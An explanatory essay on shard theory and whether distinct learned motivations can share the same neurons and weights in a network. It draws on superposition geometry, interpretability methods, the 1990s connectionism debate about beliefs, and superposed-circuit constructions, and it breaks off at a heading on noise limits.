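# Shared computation among shards: whether learned motivations can be distinct when they use the same parts of a neural network

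## What shards are and what they might share

Shard theory is an account of how a learning system comes to have values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, set it out in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In their view, a person has many tendencies rather than a single goal or a fixed scale that ranks every outcome. Each tendency is active only in some situations, and each grew because acting on it once led to reward. Pope and Turner call these tendencies shards, or "contextually activated influences on decision-making".

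Pope and Turner wrote about people, but their theory relies on reinforcement learning, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Engineers train many artificial neural networks by a version of the same method, and in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope presented the theory as an account of values in deep learning systems too. A neural network is a large set of connected, adjustable numbers, and several shards may have to use the same part of it.

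### From a sip of juice to a shard

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. They suppose the genome builds in a simple circuit that produces reward when the baby is hungry and her taste buds detect sugar. When she picks up the pouch and sips, the reward triggers credit assignment, the process that determines which of her recent computations to strengthen. This is called a reinforcement event. In an artificial network, a reinforcement event occurs when reward changes the network's parameters.

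After a few such events the baby has a reflex to move an arm towards a juice pouch in the centre of her view. She cannot act on juice she cannot see until her brain has the beginnings of a world model, the part of its computation that represents how things are and what would follow from her actions. If the model represents a pouch behind her and she happens to turn round, the pouch comes into view, the old reflex fires, and she drinks. The reward strengthens both turning round when the model represents juice behind her and grabbing the juice in front of her. After many repetitions, the juice reflexes become tied to concepts in the world model.

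Later still, the baby's brain learns to plan, which requires settling on one course of action. A baby who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back towards the juice reaches neither, and learning should weed out this dithering. Pope and Turner use "bidding" as a metaphor for how the brain settles on a plan. When the juice shard bids for a plan, it becomes active in a way that makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that the world model predicts will end in juice.

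The shard bids for juice rather than reward because the computations that credit assignment strengthened involved the concept of a juice pouch, and none involved the concept of a reward circuit. So the shard doesn't support a plan to stimulate the reward circuit with a wire, even if the world model correctly predicts what the wire would do. On AXRP, Pope called reward "the chisel that shapes those values". Pope and Turner offered the baby's story as speculation about mechanism, and they left out the hedges only for brevity.

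They define a shard as a set of contextually activated computations that influence decisions and were strengthened by similar past reinforcement events. The baby's juice shard consists of all the computations that sugar reward from juice has built up, including those for grabbing, turning round and supporting juice plans. A subshard is one contextually activated component of a shard, such as the rule "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it". Subshards of the same shard can favour different outcomes. For example, one subshard of a family shard may steer towards futures in which the family is happy, and another towards futures in which one's mother is proud. They belong to the same shard because they share a reinforcement history. The definition does not specify where in the brain or network the computations are, or whether anything else uses the same machinery.

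Pope and Turner added that shards are not full subagents with their own world models and mental workspaces. Shards range from simple reflexes to influences that can plan, but Pope and Turner estimate that most optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. In the discussion that followed, one of them guessed that even the most advanced shards have no private world model, though some readers dispute this. If the guess is right, the theory requires shards to share computation, even in a network with capacity to spare.

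### Three motives and one donut

Their second example shows how hard it is to infer motives from behaviour. Someone feels an urge to walk over to a donut. Perhaps the sight and smell have activated a donut shard. Perhaps a shard for pleasant experiences is active because her world model predicts that eating the donut would be pleasant. Or her friends may all be eating donuts, which activates a shard for social approval and makes her more likely to join in. All three shards could be active at once, each making her more likely to walk over. The shards could overlap in three places.

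Shards might share a world model. Whatever her motive, she has to represent where the donut is, and if shards have no world models of their own, they all use the same representation. An error in it would misdirect her whether she was walking there out of hunger, for pleasure or for company.

Shards might also share the circuitry for action. Standing up, going round the table and reaching out are the same movements whatever the motive, so a system that has learned them once doesn't need a separate copy for each motive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into the mechanisms inside trained networks, treats the more general idea that generalisation arises from shared computation as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning.

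Finally, shards might share individual neurons. Even the signals that differ between motives, such as "this would be pleasant" and "my friends would approve", may pass through the same neurons. Unlike the other two kinds of sharing, this one doesn't require the shards to have any content in common.

### A small network in words

A simplified network that controls a simulated donut-eater can illustrate these terms. The network receives a picture of a room from above and a few readings of the donut-eater's state, and outputs the donut-eater's next step.

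The network's parameters, or weights, are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. They are fixed after training and stay the same for every picture. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular picture, so they change when the donut moves. One group of parameters makes up a filter that passes over the picture and responds to donut-like patches. This produces a channel, a grid of activations that is high at the donut's square and near zero elsewhere. Other parameters turn a peak on the left of the grid into a step to the left. The channel, the units that take input from it and the connections between them form a circuit, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as a subgraph of a network that implements a specific algorithmic function.

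Now suppose the network has only two neurons to represent three further quantities, which researchers call features: the current strengths of hunger, expected pleasure and expected approval. It can represent all three through superposition, which means storing or computing more features than there are neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the geometry of three features in two dimensions.

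The two activations can be plotted as a point, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. A direction is an arrow from the origin, representing a fixed pattern across the two neurons. Hunger, pleasure and approval each have an arrow of length one, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. An active feature moves the point in the direction of its arrow. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow and replaces any negative result with zero. The table applies this to the donut motives, each absent or at strength 1.

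| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Hunger read back | Pleasure read back | Approval read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasure alone | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Approval alone | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hunger and pleasure | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasure alone, neuron 1 silenced | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
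| Pleasure alone, neuron 2 silenced | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When only one motive is present, the readout is perfect. When two are present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel, so no decoder could distinguish a network with every motive from one with none. This leakage between overlapping directions is called interference.

Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues analyse an even smaller case, two features on one neuron, where one feature raises the activation by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. If each is present on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other, the readout is wrong only when both are present, on a fraction p² of inputs. It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99 per cent at p = 0.01 and about 57 per cent at p = 0.3. This recovery depends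 on a nonlinear step that replaces negative results with zero. The best purely linear readout recovers only half the variance, however rare the features are, so a researcher who finds little sign of a motive with a linear probe has not shown that it is absent.

The motives for eating a donut are not independent. A plate of donuts at a party is likely to activate hunger, pleasure and approval together, and a network rewarded at parties would perform poorly with the arrangement in the table. How much shards can overlap in practice depends on how often their contexts occur together, which the geometry alone does not determine.

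In the table, neuron 1 responds to all three motives, which makes it polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If hunger and pleasure each start with their own neuron and both arrows are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both motives. The arrows are still at right angles, so the next layer can read both exactly. The same neurons can therefore carry two motives without interference. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap of directions, not by the responses of neurons, to distinguish it from polysemanticity.

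Researchers have two main ways of finding out what a component does. Ablation removes or neutralises it to see what behaviour depends on it. The last two rows of the table show ablations. Silencing neuron 1 reduces pleasure by a quarter (and would eliminate hunger), while silencing neuron 2 turns pure pleasure into a weak, equal mixture of pleasure and approval. The second method uses a steering vector, a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to change behaviour without retraining. Adding the pleasure arrow when only hunger is active produces the activations in the "hunger and pleasure" row. Pleasure rises from zero to a half, but hunger also falls by half, even though the intervention was meant to change only pleasure.

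Such interventions matter because a feature can be readable from a network's activations without the network using it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that starts with evidence that the information is present in the activations. Near the top is evidence that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a similar approach, in which researchers propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and test the predictions by intervening on the network.

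The arrows are given in the donut network, but researchers have to find them in a real one. The architecture is little help because neurons and attention heads (the units that move information between words in a language model) are both polysemantic, and some representations seem to span several layers. Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few components from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary can hold more directions than there are neurons, such as three directions for the donut network's two neurons. A penalty or limit during training keeps most of the entries switched off for any one input.

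These dictionaries are imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that replaced the real activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The entries also vary with the autoencoder's training data. Shi and colleagues report that, on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions barely move from a random start score close to fully trained ones. An entry is therefore best treated as a candidate for something the network uses. It is also a pattern in activations, and further work is needed to find which parameters produce it.

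### Distinctness, counting and balance

Shards might be distinct even without distinct parameters. Suppose that hunger, pleasure and approval depend on the same donut channel, the same walking circuit and the same neurons in between, so that no parameter serves only one of them. Pope and Turner's definition could still separate the three by history, because food, pleasant experiences and the company of friends led to different reinforcement events. But the trained network might not retain a difference that a researcher could detect or act on.

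Sharing also complicates claims about how many shards there are and how strongly each one counts. An observer might credit the donut-eater with three shards, or with one donut-approaching shard that has three triggers. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Pope whether any given shard can operate both when a person thinks up plans and when she compares them. Pope answered that there might be specialised shards for each job, or different versions of the same underlying shard, and that he had no basis for preferring one description. Claims about relative strength, such as "hunger counts for twice as much as approval", may also be hard to check. The natural test is to weaken hunger, leave approval alone and see how the behaviour changes, but this may not be possible in a network with shared parts.

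## Arguments about what makes two influences distinct

People who disagree about shards often have different tests of distinctness in mind. One is common origin: two computations belong to the same shard if similar reinforcement events strengthened them, and to different shards if their histories differ. Another is separate parts, which requires each influence to have parameters or neurons that the other doesn't use. A third is causal separability, which requires an intervention that changes one influence but not the other, such as weakening hunger while leaving approval alone.

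These tests give the same answer when the influences share nothing. The table applies them to four ways the donut network's two neurons could carry hunger and pleasure, assuming that food built up the hunger motive and other pleasant experiences built up the pleasure motive.

| How the neurons carry hunger and pleasure | Different origins? | Separate neurons? | Causally separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
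| One neuron each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both neurons, arrows at right angles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both neurons, arrows 120 degrees apart | Yes | No | Only when the other motive is absent |
| Both neurons, the same arrow for both | Yes | No | No |

Even in the last row, a researcher might be able to separate the motives earlier in the network, where an empty stomach triggers one and the prospect of something pleasant triggers the other. Whether two motives are causally separable therefore depends on where in the network the researcher intervenes and on the kind of intervention.

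### Common origin

A summary of shard theory by CHAI, Turner's research centre, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The resulting reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, and both thoughts then belong to a friendship shard. They need not share any machinery, since planning an evening and composing a joke are different tasks. Strangers' laughter may also have strengthened the joke-telling machinery, in which case it belongs to a second shard as well. If shards are distinguished by the rewards that strengthened them, two shards can share parts and still be distinct.

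A problem with the common-origin test is that a difference in origin may be undetectable in the trained network. Two networks with identical parameters give the same output for every input and respond in the same way to every ablation. Suppose that one of them learned to approach donuts from sugar reward alone, and the other from sugar and praise. Under the common-origin test they have different shards, but no experiment on the trained networks could reveal the difference. Different training histories are unlikely to produce identical parameters in practice, but the example shows that a claim about history doesn't by itself support a prediction such as "removing hunger will leave approval intact".

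It is also unclear how similar two reinforcement events have to be to count as building the same shard. A donut at a party brings sugar and approval at once, and nothing in the resulting parameter change marks which part came from which. One later proposal groups shards by the parameter updates that built them, in an attempt to define this similarity precisely.

### Separate parts

The inside of a network that has shards can be pictured in two ways. In the first, training builds several loosely coupled subnetworks, each of which implements some behaviour that earned reward in the past. A subnetwork becomes more active the more the present situation resembles those in which it earned reward. The active subnetworks then compete through a step such as a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In the second, the network is one big circuit. Each reward adjusts the whole network, slightly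 raising or lowering the probability of every action, and no separate part of it is, say, a juice shard.

One intermediate possibility is that a network uses most of its computation for classifying the situation, and then produces only the action that suits it. Any competition would be between interpretations of the situation, and the network would have no separate circuits for juice-seeking and approval-seeking.

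The evidence from other kinds of network is mixed. In image classifiers, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors. Features in higher layers tend to depend on many features below them, which looks more like one big circuit. Researchers have isolated somewhat more independent circuits in language models, including one that continues a sequence the model has already seen. But an image classifier doesn't choose between rewarded courses of action, so its internal organisation is weak evidence about an agent that does.

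Some readers of Pope and Turner have asked whether "many shards" predicts anything that "one network for assigning value" doesn't, since ordinary networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts. If shards are loosely coupled subnetworks, damage to one region should remove one motive and largely spare the rest, whereas if they are all one big circuit, the same damage should impair the other motives too. The claim that shards only have different triggers is compatible with either result.

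World models raise the same issue. One reader used evidence about human memory to dispute the guess that even the most advanced shards have no private world model. People who are upset find it easier to remember bad things about their lives, and different emotional states tend to activate different shards, so shards may rely on different memories. The reader also cited an account of how people choose between, say, an apple and a chocolate bar. In this account, a person remembers how each one tasted and how she felt after eating it. These memories are stored in physically separate networks and pass one at a time through a narrow channel to the neurons that accumulate evidence, which may be why such decisions take time.

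If this account is right, the memory that licking juice tasted sweet is a miniature world model and is also a shard or an important part of one. A child's memories of adults teaching her to say "thank you" would form a separate model that contains nothing about juice. Shards would then have separate world models after all.

The two sides may mean different things by a "private world model". The original guess, made with an admission of ignorance about how advanced shards work, was that a shard can't consult a model in relative isolation from other shards. The reply shows that shards might use different contents, but they could also do that by drawing on different entries in a common store. Even if each memory has its own network, all the memories have to pass through the same channel and reach the same evidence-accumulating neurons, so the proposal combines separate parts with shared ones.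 It is also a proposal about brains, and an artificial network needn't have the same layout.

### Whether a shard has to be in one place

A more radical position is that shards are not in the network. Nobody would try to understand a king from the arrangement of his molecules, because he is a king because of his place among farmers and bandits, and any information about that place is spread thinly across the molecules. Structures in the world likewise leave imprints on a network during training, and there is no reason to expect these imprints to be concentrated in one part of the parameters or activations. On this view, studying how the training data influence the network is better than looking inside it. "Shard" here covers structures in the world itself, so the position is broader than a denial of Pope and Turner's theory.

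Critics of this position point out that "one spot" is ambiguous. If it means a particular set of the network's parameters, they agree that shards probably have no such spot. But the same parameters can also be described by the steps of the algorithm the network learned. The units of that description may not line up with neurons, layers or attention heads, but they are just as real. In the second row of the table, for example, a direction across two neurons stands for hunger, although neither neuron does on its own.

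There is also a reason to expect some concentration in activations, even if there is none in parameters. Several later computations may depend on the same fact about a situation, such as whether friends are watching. A network does better if they all use one upstream feature for that fact than if each relies on its own incomplete copy.

One reply is that a language model writes text by repeatedly taking its own output as input, so an algorithm that extends over many words isn't contained in a single pass through the network. This seems right for long plans, but it applies less to a motive that makes one next step more likely than another, because that influence has to operate within the pass that chooses the step.

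### Causal separability

Critics who appeal to a better description of the parameters need a standard for when a description is true of a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the theory of causal abstraction can provide one. Under this theory, a researcher compares a small causal model with the large system it is supposed to describe. For the donut-eater, the small model might have variables for hunger, approval and the next step. The researcher matches each variable to a pattern in the network and checks that changing the pattern has the effect the small model predicts. The pattern may be a direction spread over every neuron in a layer, so two variables can be distinct without occupying separate parts of the network.

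This test is too easy to pass, though, if any intervention is allowed. A researcher could write a rule that overrides the network's output only when friends are in view, which would "separate" approval from hunger in any network, even one with a single tendency to approach donuts. The interventions therefore have to be fairly simple, such as adding the same direction on every input, and they should work in situations that weren't used to find them.

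She also has to decide how much change in the other influence to accept. The interference between arrows 120 degrees apart would ruin a measurement of the strength of hunger alone, but it might not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the donut-eater has more than one motive. Causal separability is a matter of degree, unlike common origin or a strict requirement of separate parts.

### An older argument about beliefs

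Philosophers had a similar dispute in the 1990s about whether neural networks leave room for beliefs. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had described networks whose numerical variables correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Connectionism is the project of modelling the mind with such networks. Stich's commentary on that paper, *From connectionism to eliminativism*, suggested that the success of Smolensky's approach would have radical consequences for folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires.

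Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) developed this suggestion into a full argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They concluded that if a certain kind of network is the right model of human memory, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't. They took no position on whether such networks are the right model.

The argument begins with three things that common sense requires of beliefs, which Ramsey and colleagues together call propositional modularity. Beliefs must be functionally discrete, have a content that one can state, and help cause other beliefs and behaviour. Functional discreteness is the requirement that matters for shared computation.

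One argument is that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He needed a lot of background knowledge to form that belief, but once he has that knowledge, he can gain or lose the belief on its own.

The other is that a belief or desire can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do either at her office. Common sense allows that she went there only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though the wish to send e-mail would have taken her there if she hadn't had the other wish. The same is true of beliefs. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and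 that the train is out of service, and he may infer that the butler is lying from either fact or from both.

Older models of memory easily meet these requirements. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to concepts, so a researcher can delete one node without changing the rest. She can also identify which nodes became active during a search.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network for which, they argued, none of this is possible. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions about animals, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have fleas"), until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified some propositions outside the training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

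A network of this shape has 68 weights and five biases, which are numbers added to a unit's input. Each answer depends on many of these parameters, and each parameter helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer.

Network B was trained in the same way as Network A, on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be one more node. But Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences can be singled out as the belief that fish have eggs.

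The comparison also supports an argument about kinds. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur are alike in a way that supports generalisations about what they will infer and say. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. But Ramsey and colleagues held that these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe, and so form a "chaotically disjunctive set".

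One of several objections Ramsey and colleagues considered is that Network A may have a hidden code like a word processor's. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody could find it by casual inspection, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that Network A might have such a code, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critic.

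Another suggestion was that a belief is the pattern of activations a proposition produces in the four hidden units. They answered that a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a pattern of activations exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and a network has at most one such pattern at a time.

The last suggestion was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie Clouseau's disposition concerning the train and his disposition concerning the hotel, so there is no obvious way to say that only the first played a part in an inference.

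### Editing Network A

Ramsey and colleagues printed the input code for each proposition, which makes it possible to check more exactly how inseparable the propositions are. Each code has eight digits for the animal and eight for the attribute. The code for "eggs" switches on the ninth and tenth input units, which are off in all of the original 16 propositions. The eight weights leading from those units therefore had no effect on any of Network A's 16 answers. Changing four of these weights could give "Fish have eggs" exactly the same hidden activations as "Dogs have fur", and so an output above 0.9, without changing any of the 16 answers.

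So the seventeenth proposition can be added to Network A on its own. The widespread differences between the two networks come from training a second network on the whole list, so they don't show that a discrete addition was impossible.

However, this clean edit depends on a quirk of the coding. The original propositions are harder to separate because the code for "Dogs have fur" is a combination of three others.

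| Proposition | Animal | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fleas | 11000011 | 00111111 |
| minus Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 |
| plus Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 |
| equals Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 |

Each hidden unit first adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, so whatever the weights are, its total for fur equals its total for fleas, minus its total for legs, plus its total for fins. No change to the first layer can alter the hidden response to "Dogs have fur" without also altering the hidden response to at least one of the other three.

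A network of this size could still reject "Dogs have fur" and answer the other 15 correctly, since four hidden units are enough to compute the altered list. Changing Network A in this way would generally disturb how it processes other propositions, but their answers could stay correct because an output can shift somewhat without crossing from true to false. "Dogs have fur" is thus separable from its neighbours only if we judge by final answers and ignore the hidden layer. Ramsey and colleagues were right that these propositions are entangled in the hidden layer, but that doesn't settle whether the network could lose just one belief.

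### Replies from Clark, Forster and Saidel, and Smolensky

The philosopher Andy Clark accepted that each belief must have its own effects but denied that each needs a distinct inner state. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent wouldn't have performed the action without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and phones for help. She wouldn't have phoned without the belief that there had been a crash, but she would still have phoned without the belief that cats have fur. This test seems to identify the cause even in a network that stores its beliefs thoroughly mixed together.

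Stich replied with an example in which Clouseau's belief about the train led him to his conclusion and his belief about the hotel played no part. If he hadn't had the train belief, the hotel belief might have come to mind and led him to the same conclusion. The train belief then fails Clark's condition, even though it was the cause. Such cases are not unusual, since people often have more than one sufficient reason for what they do.

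This objection also limits what a simple ablation can show about motives. If hunger and approval would each be enough to make the donut-eater cross the room, she still crosses when either one is removed but not when both are. These results are the same whether hunger, approval or both originally moved her. A finer experiment would remove hunger while holding approval at the level it actually had. If approval was idle, she stops, which shows that hunger was the cause. To run this experiment, researchers must be able to measure whether a motive is idle or active.

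Clark later denied that common sense is committed to inner causes of this sort. *Dealing in Futures* argues that to say someone believes something is to comment on her overall skills and knowledge, which may depend on many specialised networks. The facts that make the comment true aren't about any inner subsystem, and only the whole organism in its surroundings may carry the belief. This is close to the position that shards are not in the network, though Clark used it to defend beliefs rather than to discourage people from looking inside.

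Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reviewed the book in which Clark worked out this view. Clark had added two requirements to rule out cases such as a robot that runs on an enormous look-up table: a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept. Stich objected that his cat would then have no beliefs, which members of his family would vigorously reject. He added that what ordinary people assume about beliefs is an empirical question, which he and Clark had both been trying to settle by reflection alone.

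Forster and Saidel (1994) gave a more technical reply in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*. They disputed the inference that if the nodes and connections encoding one representation are active, then every representation encoded by the same nodes and connections must be active too, and they offered a model as a counterexample. The reply in defense of the original argument was that the causally discrete features of their model are not truly distributed.

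The donut network suggests that the inference fails even when representations overlap. When pleasure alone is present, both neurons are active and each sends a signal to the approval readout. These signals sum to −0.5, which the next step replaces with zero, so approval has no effect on what happens next even though every neuron that carries it is active. The arrows for pleasure and approval are 120 degrees apart, so the example isn't equivalent to giving each motive its own neuron. However, the example doesn't provide the same independence when several motives are active together.

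Daniel Haybron argued in a 2000 paper, summarised on PhilArchive, that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected items of stored information arises because the storage is superpositional, not because it is distributed. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* gives the philosopher Tim van Gelder's definition of superposition, which is that two concepts are superposed if the same resources represent both. This is looser than the definition by overlapping directions. The word processor's sentences are distributed but not superposed, because each address holds part of only one sentence. Haybron built on Clark's account of causes to argue that even superposition doesn't undermine explanations that cite selected stored items.

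Smolensky also joined the debate, and Stich and Ted Warfield replied jointly to him and Clark. Smolensky's 1988 position suggests a response to the argument about kinds. He compared the relation between connectionist and traditional models of the mind to that between quantum and classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues noted that the move to quantum mechanics arguably left the objects of the older theory in existence, and they preferred a comparison with caloric, the heat fluid that physicists abandoned. Smolensky's view suggests that what believers have in common may be numerical relations among many weights rather than a shared part. For networks built like Network A, the weight settings that give "Dogs have fur" an output above 0.9 form a definite region in the space of possible settings. Whether that region is a scientific kind or only a restatement of the behaviour depends on what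 else is true of the networks inside it.

Other critics questioned how much the argument could prove even if its description of the network is right. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that a theory can fail to vindicate common sense without showing it to be false. Quantum physics, for example, doesn't imply that there are no tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that simple networks like this one, in which signals only travel forwards, are too weak to explain basic abilities such as short-term memory. The absence of discrete beliefs in Network A would then be little evidence about networks that could support human thought.

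### What carries over to motivations

If distinctness means causal separability, the argument by Ramsey and colleagues fails at the step from shared weights to the absence of discrete states. They had good grounds for saying that each weight bears on many propositions. But as their own discussion of the word processor shows, functional discreteness depends on whether one item can change while the others remain. Storing the items in separate parts would be sufficient for that, but it isn't necessary.

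Two parts of the argument still hold. First, anyone who attributes several shards to a network because its behaviour varies still has to find interventions that separate them, since the possibility that such interventions exist is not evidence that they do. Second, the argument requires an influence to be active on some occasions and idle on others. Finding a way to remove hunger without removing approval shows that the network has two influences, but it doesn't show which of them made the donut-eater cross the room on a particular occasion.

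Stich later retreated from the conclusion that beliefs might not exist. He came to think that when a theory is seriously wrong about the things it describes, there is often no fact about whether those things are unreal or just different from their description. The same could be true of shards. If a network's motives turn out to be only partly separable, people may still disagree about whether it "really" has shards after they agree on the effect of every intervention.

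Ramsey and colleagues claimed that their argument extends straightforwardly from beliefs to desires and other attitudes, and Alice's two reasons for going to the office are desires. But the analogy between their network and one with shards is weak in several ways.

Network A evaluates one proposition at a time, so it never has to combine two stored propositions in a single output. Motives, however, often bear on the same choice and may agree or conflict. Network A therefore has no counterpart to the hardest case for overlapping shards, in which several are active at once.

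Beliefs are supposed to persist while their owner is thinking about something else, which is an objection to identifying them with activation patterns. This objection is also less damaging to shards. Shards are contextually activated by definition, so the theory may need only a lasting disposition in the weights and a temporary pattern in the activations. A network has only one overall pattern at a time, but that pattern can be the sum of several directions, as when hunger and pleasure are both present.

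A shard also doesn't need content that someone could state in a sentence. Pope and Turner allow for shards that are little more than reflexes, and for shards whose subshards favour different outcomes. Such a shard could fail the requirement of propositional modularity and still be a distinct influence on behaviour. Strength also matters more for motives than for the answers of Network A, whose training pushed every answer towards true or false. A motive can make an action slightly more likely, and a researcher can measure how much an intervention on one motive affects another.

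The older argument applies best to a network whose training did not require it to separate its motives. If food, pleasant experiences and the approval of friends had always occurred together, a single direction could have represented all three motives. An observer could not then tell from the network's parameters or activations which motive moved the donut-eater, even with a complete record of the rewards that shaped them.

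## Networks built so that many circuits share the same neurons

The donut network carried three motives on two neurons, but it only stored them. A harder question is whether whole computations can share neurons and stay separate. Some of the clearest evidence comes from networks designed to do this. Their designers already know the circuits and do not have to infer them from behaviour.

### Many models in one set of weights

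Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) wanted a single network to learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Their method, described in *Superposition of many models into one*, adds the weights of all the models together and gives each model a key that recovers it from the sum.

In the simplest version, a key is a random list of 1s and −1s, with one entry for each input to a layer. To store a model, the method multiplies each of the model's weights by the matching key entry and adds the results to the store. To run the model, it multiplies the inputs by the same key before applying the stored weights. This effectively multiplies the model's own weights by their key a second time, which restores their original values because −1 times −1 is 1. The other models' weights were stored with different keys, so their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel.

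Suppose K models have weights w₁ to w_K and keys c₁ to c_K. The store is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Kc_K, where each product is taken entry by entry. Applying the first key gives w₁ + (w₂c₂ + … + w_Kc_K)c₁, where everything after w₁ is noise. Cheung and colleagues showed that this noise averages to zero and that its squared size, relative to the signal, is roughly proportional to (K − 1)/M for a layer with M inputs. With 50 models, that ratio is about 0.38 for 128 inputs and 0.024 for 2,048.

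They tested the method on 50 versions of a task in which a network identifies handwritten digits. Each version scrambled the pixels differently, and the network trained on one version after another. At the end, an ordinary network averaged 61.8 per cent accuracy on the last ten versions, and a network with plus-or-minus-one keys averaged 97.6 per cent. When the hidden layers had 2,048 units, training on 49 more versions barely changed accuracy on the first.

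Every model in this network uses every weight. Someone who had kept a copy of one model's weights could still delete that model by multiplying the copy by the model's key and subtracting the result from the shared weights. This would change nearly all the shared weights, but it would remove only that model and slightly reduce the noise in the others. The models therefore have the functional discreteness that Ramsey and colleagues thought Network A lacked, even though no model has its own parameters.

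The main difference from shards is that Cheung and colleagues supplied the key for each task from outside the network, which ran one model at a time. Nobody gives the donut-eater's network a key that selects hunger or approval as the relevant motive, and both may be active at once.

### Many small circuits in one large network

A construction from 2024, which its designers corrected in 2025, comes closer to shards because the input determines which circuits are active, and several can run on the same input. It embeds T small networks, or circuits, in one large network with the same number of layers. Each circuit has d neurons per layer, and the large network has D. The circuits have more neurons in total than the large network does, so they have to share. At most z circuits are active on any one input, and an inactive circuit has all its neurons at zero.

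The designers later built such a network by hand, with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of four neurons per layer.

The first step is to assign neurons to circuits by dividing the 1,000 neurons in a layer into four groups of 250. A circuit's first neuron gets six copies in the first group, its second neuron gets six copies in the second group, and so on, so copies of two different neurons from the same circuit never share a neuron in the layer. The copies are spaced so that any two circuits share at most one neuron in each group. Each circuit uses 24 neurons in every layer, and each of the 1,000 neurons serves about 13 circuits.

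The network writes a circuit neuron's value to all six copies and reads it by averaging them. Suppose the hunger and approval circuits share one neuron in the first group, and only hunger is active, with a value of 1. The network should read 0 for the approval circuit's first neuron, but it reads 1/6, or about 0.17. With more copies, a single shared neuron causes a smaller error.

The designers then choose the weights between consecutive layers. For each circuit, they work out the weights that would read its values from the previous layer, apply the circuit's own weights, and write the results to its neurons in the next layer. They add these weights together for all the circuits. They also reshuffle the assignment of neurons at each layer, so that two circuits that collide in one layer usually don't collide in the next. They can avoid any error in the first layer because they can place the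 inputs wherever they like.

Most pairs of circuits that share a neuron share none of the weights that set each circuit apart from the rest. For each circuit, those weights connect 24 neurons to 24 neurons, so they make up at most 576 of the million weights between two layers. That comes to about 0.3 circuits per weight, compared with 13 circuits per neuron. In the network of Cheung and colleagues, by contrast, every model uses every weight.

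In an ablation, silencing one neuron would reduce one value in each of about 13 circuits by a sixth, which might look like evidence that the network has no separate circuits. Silencing all six copies of one approval neuron would eliminate that neuron's value, but no other circuit would lose more than a sixth of any value. So a researcher could largely separate the approval circuit from the others, but only if they knew which six neurons to silence together.

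### How noise limits the number of active circuits

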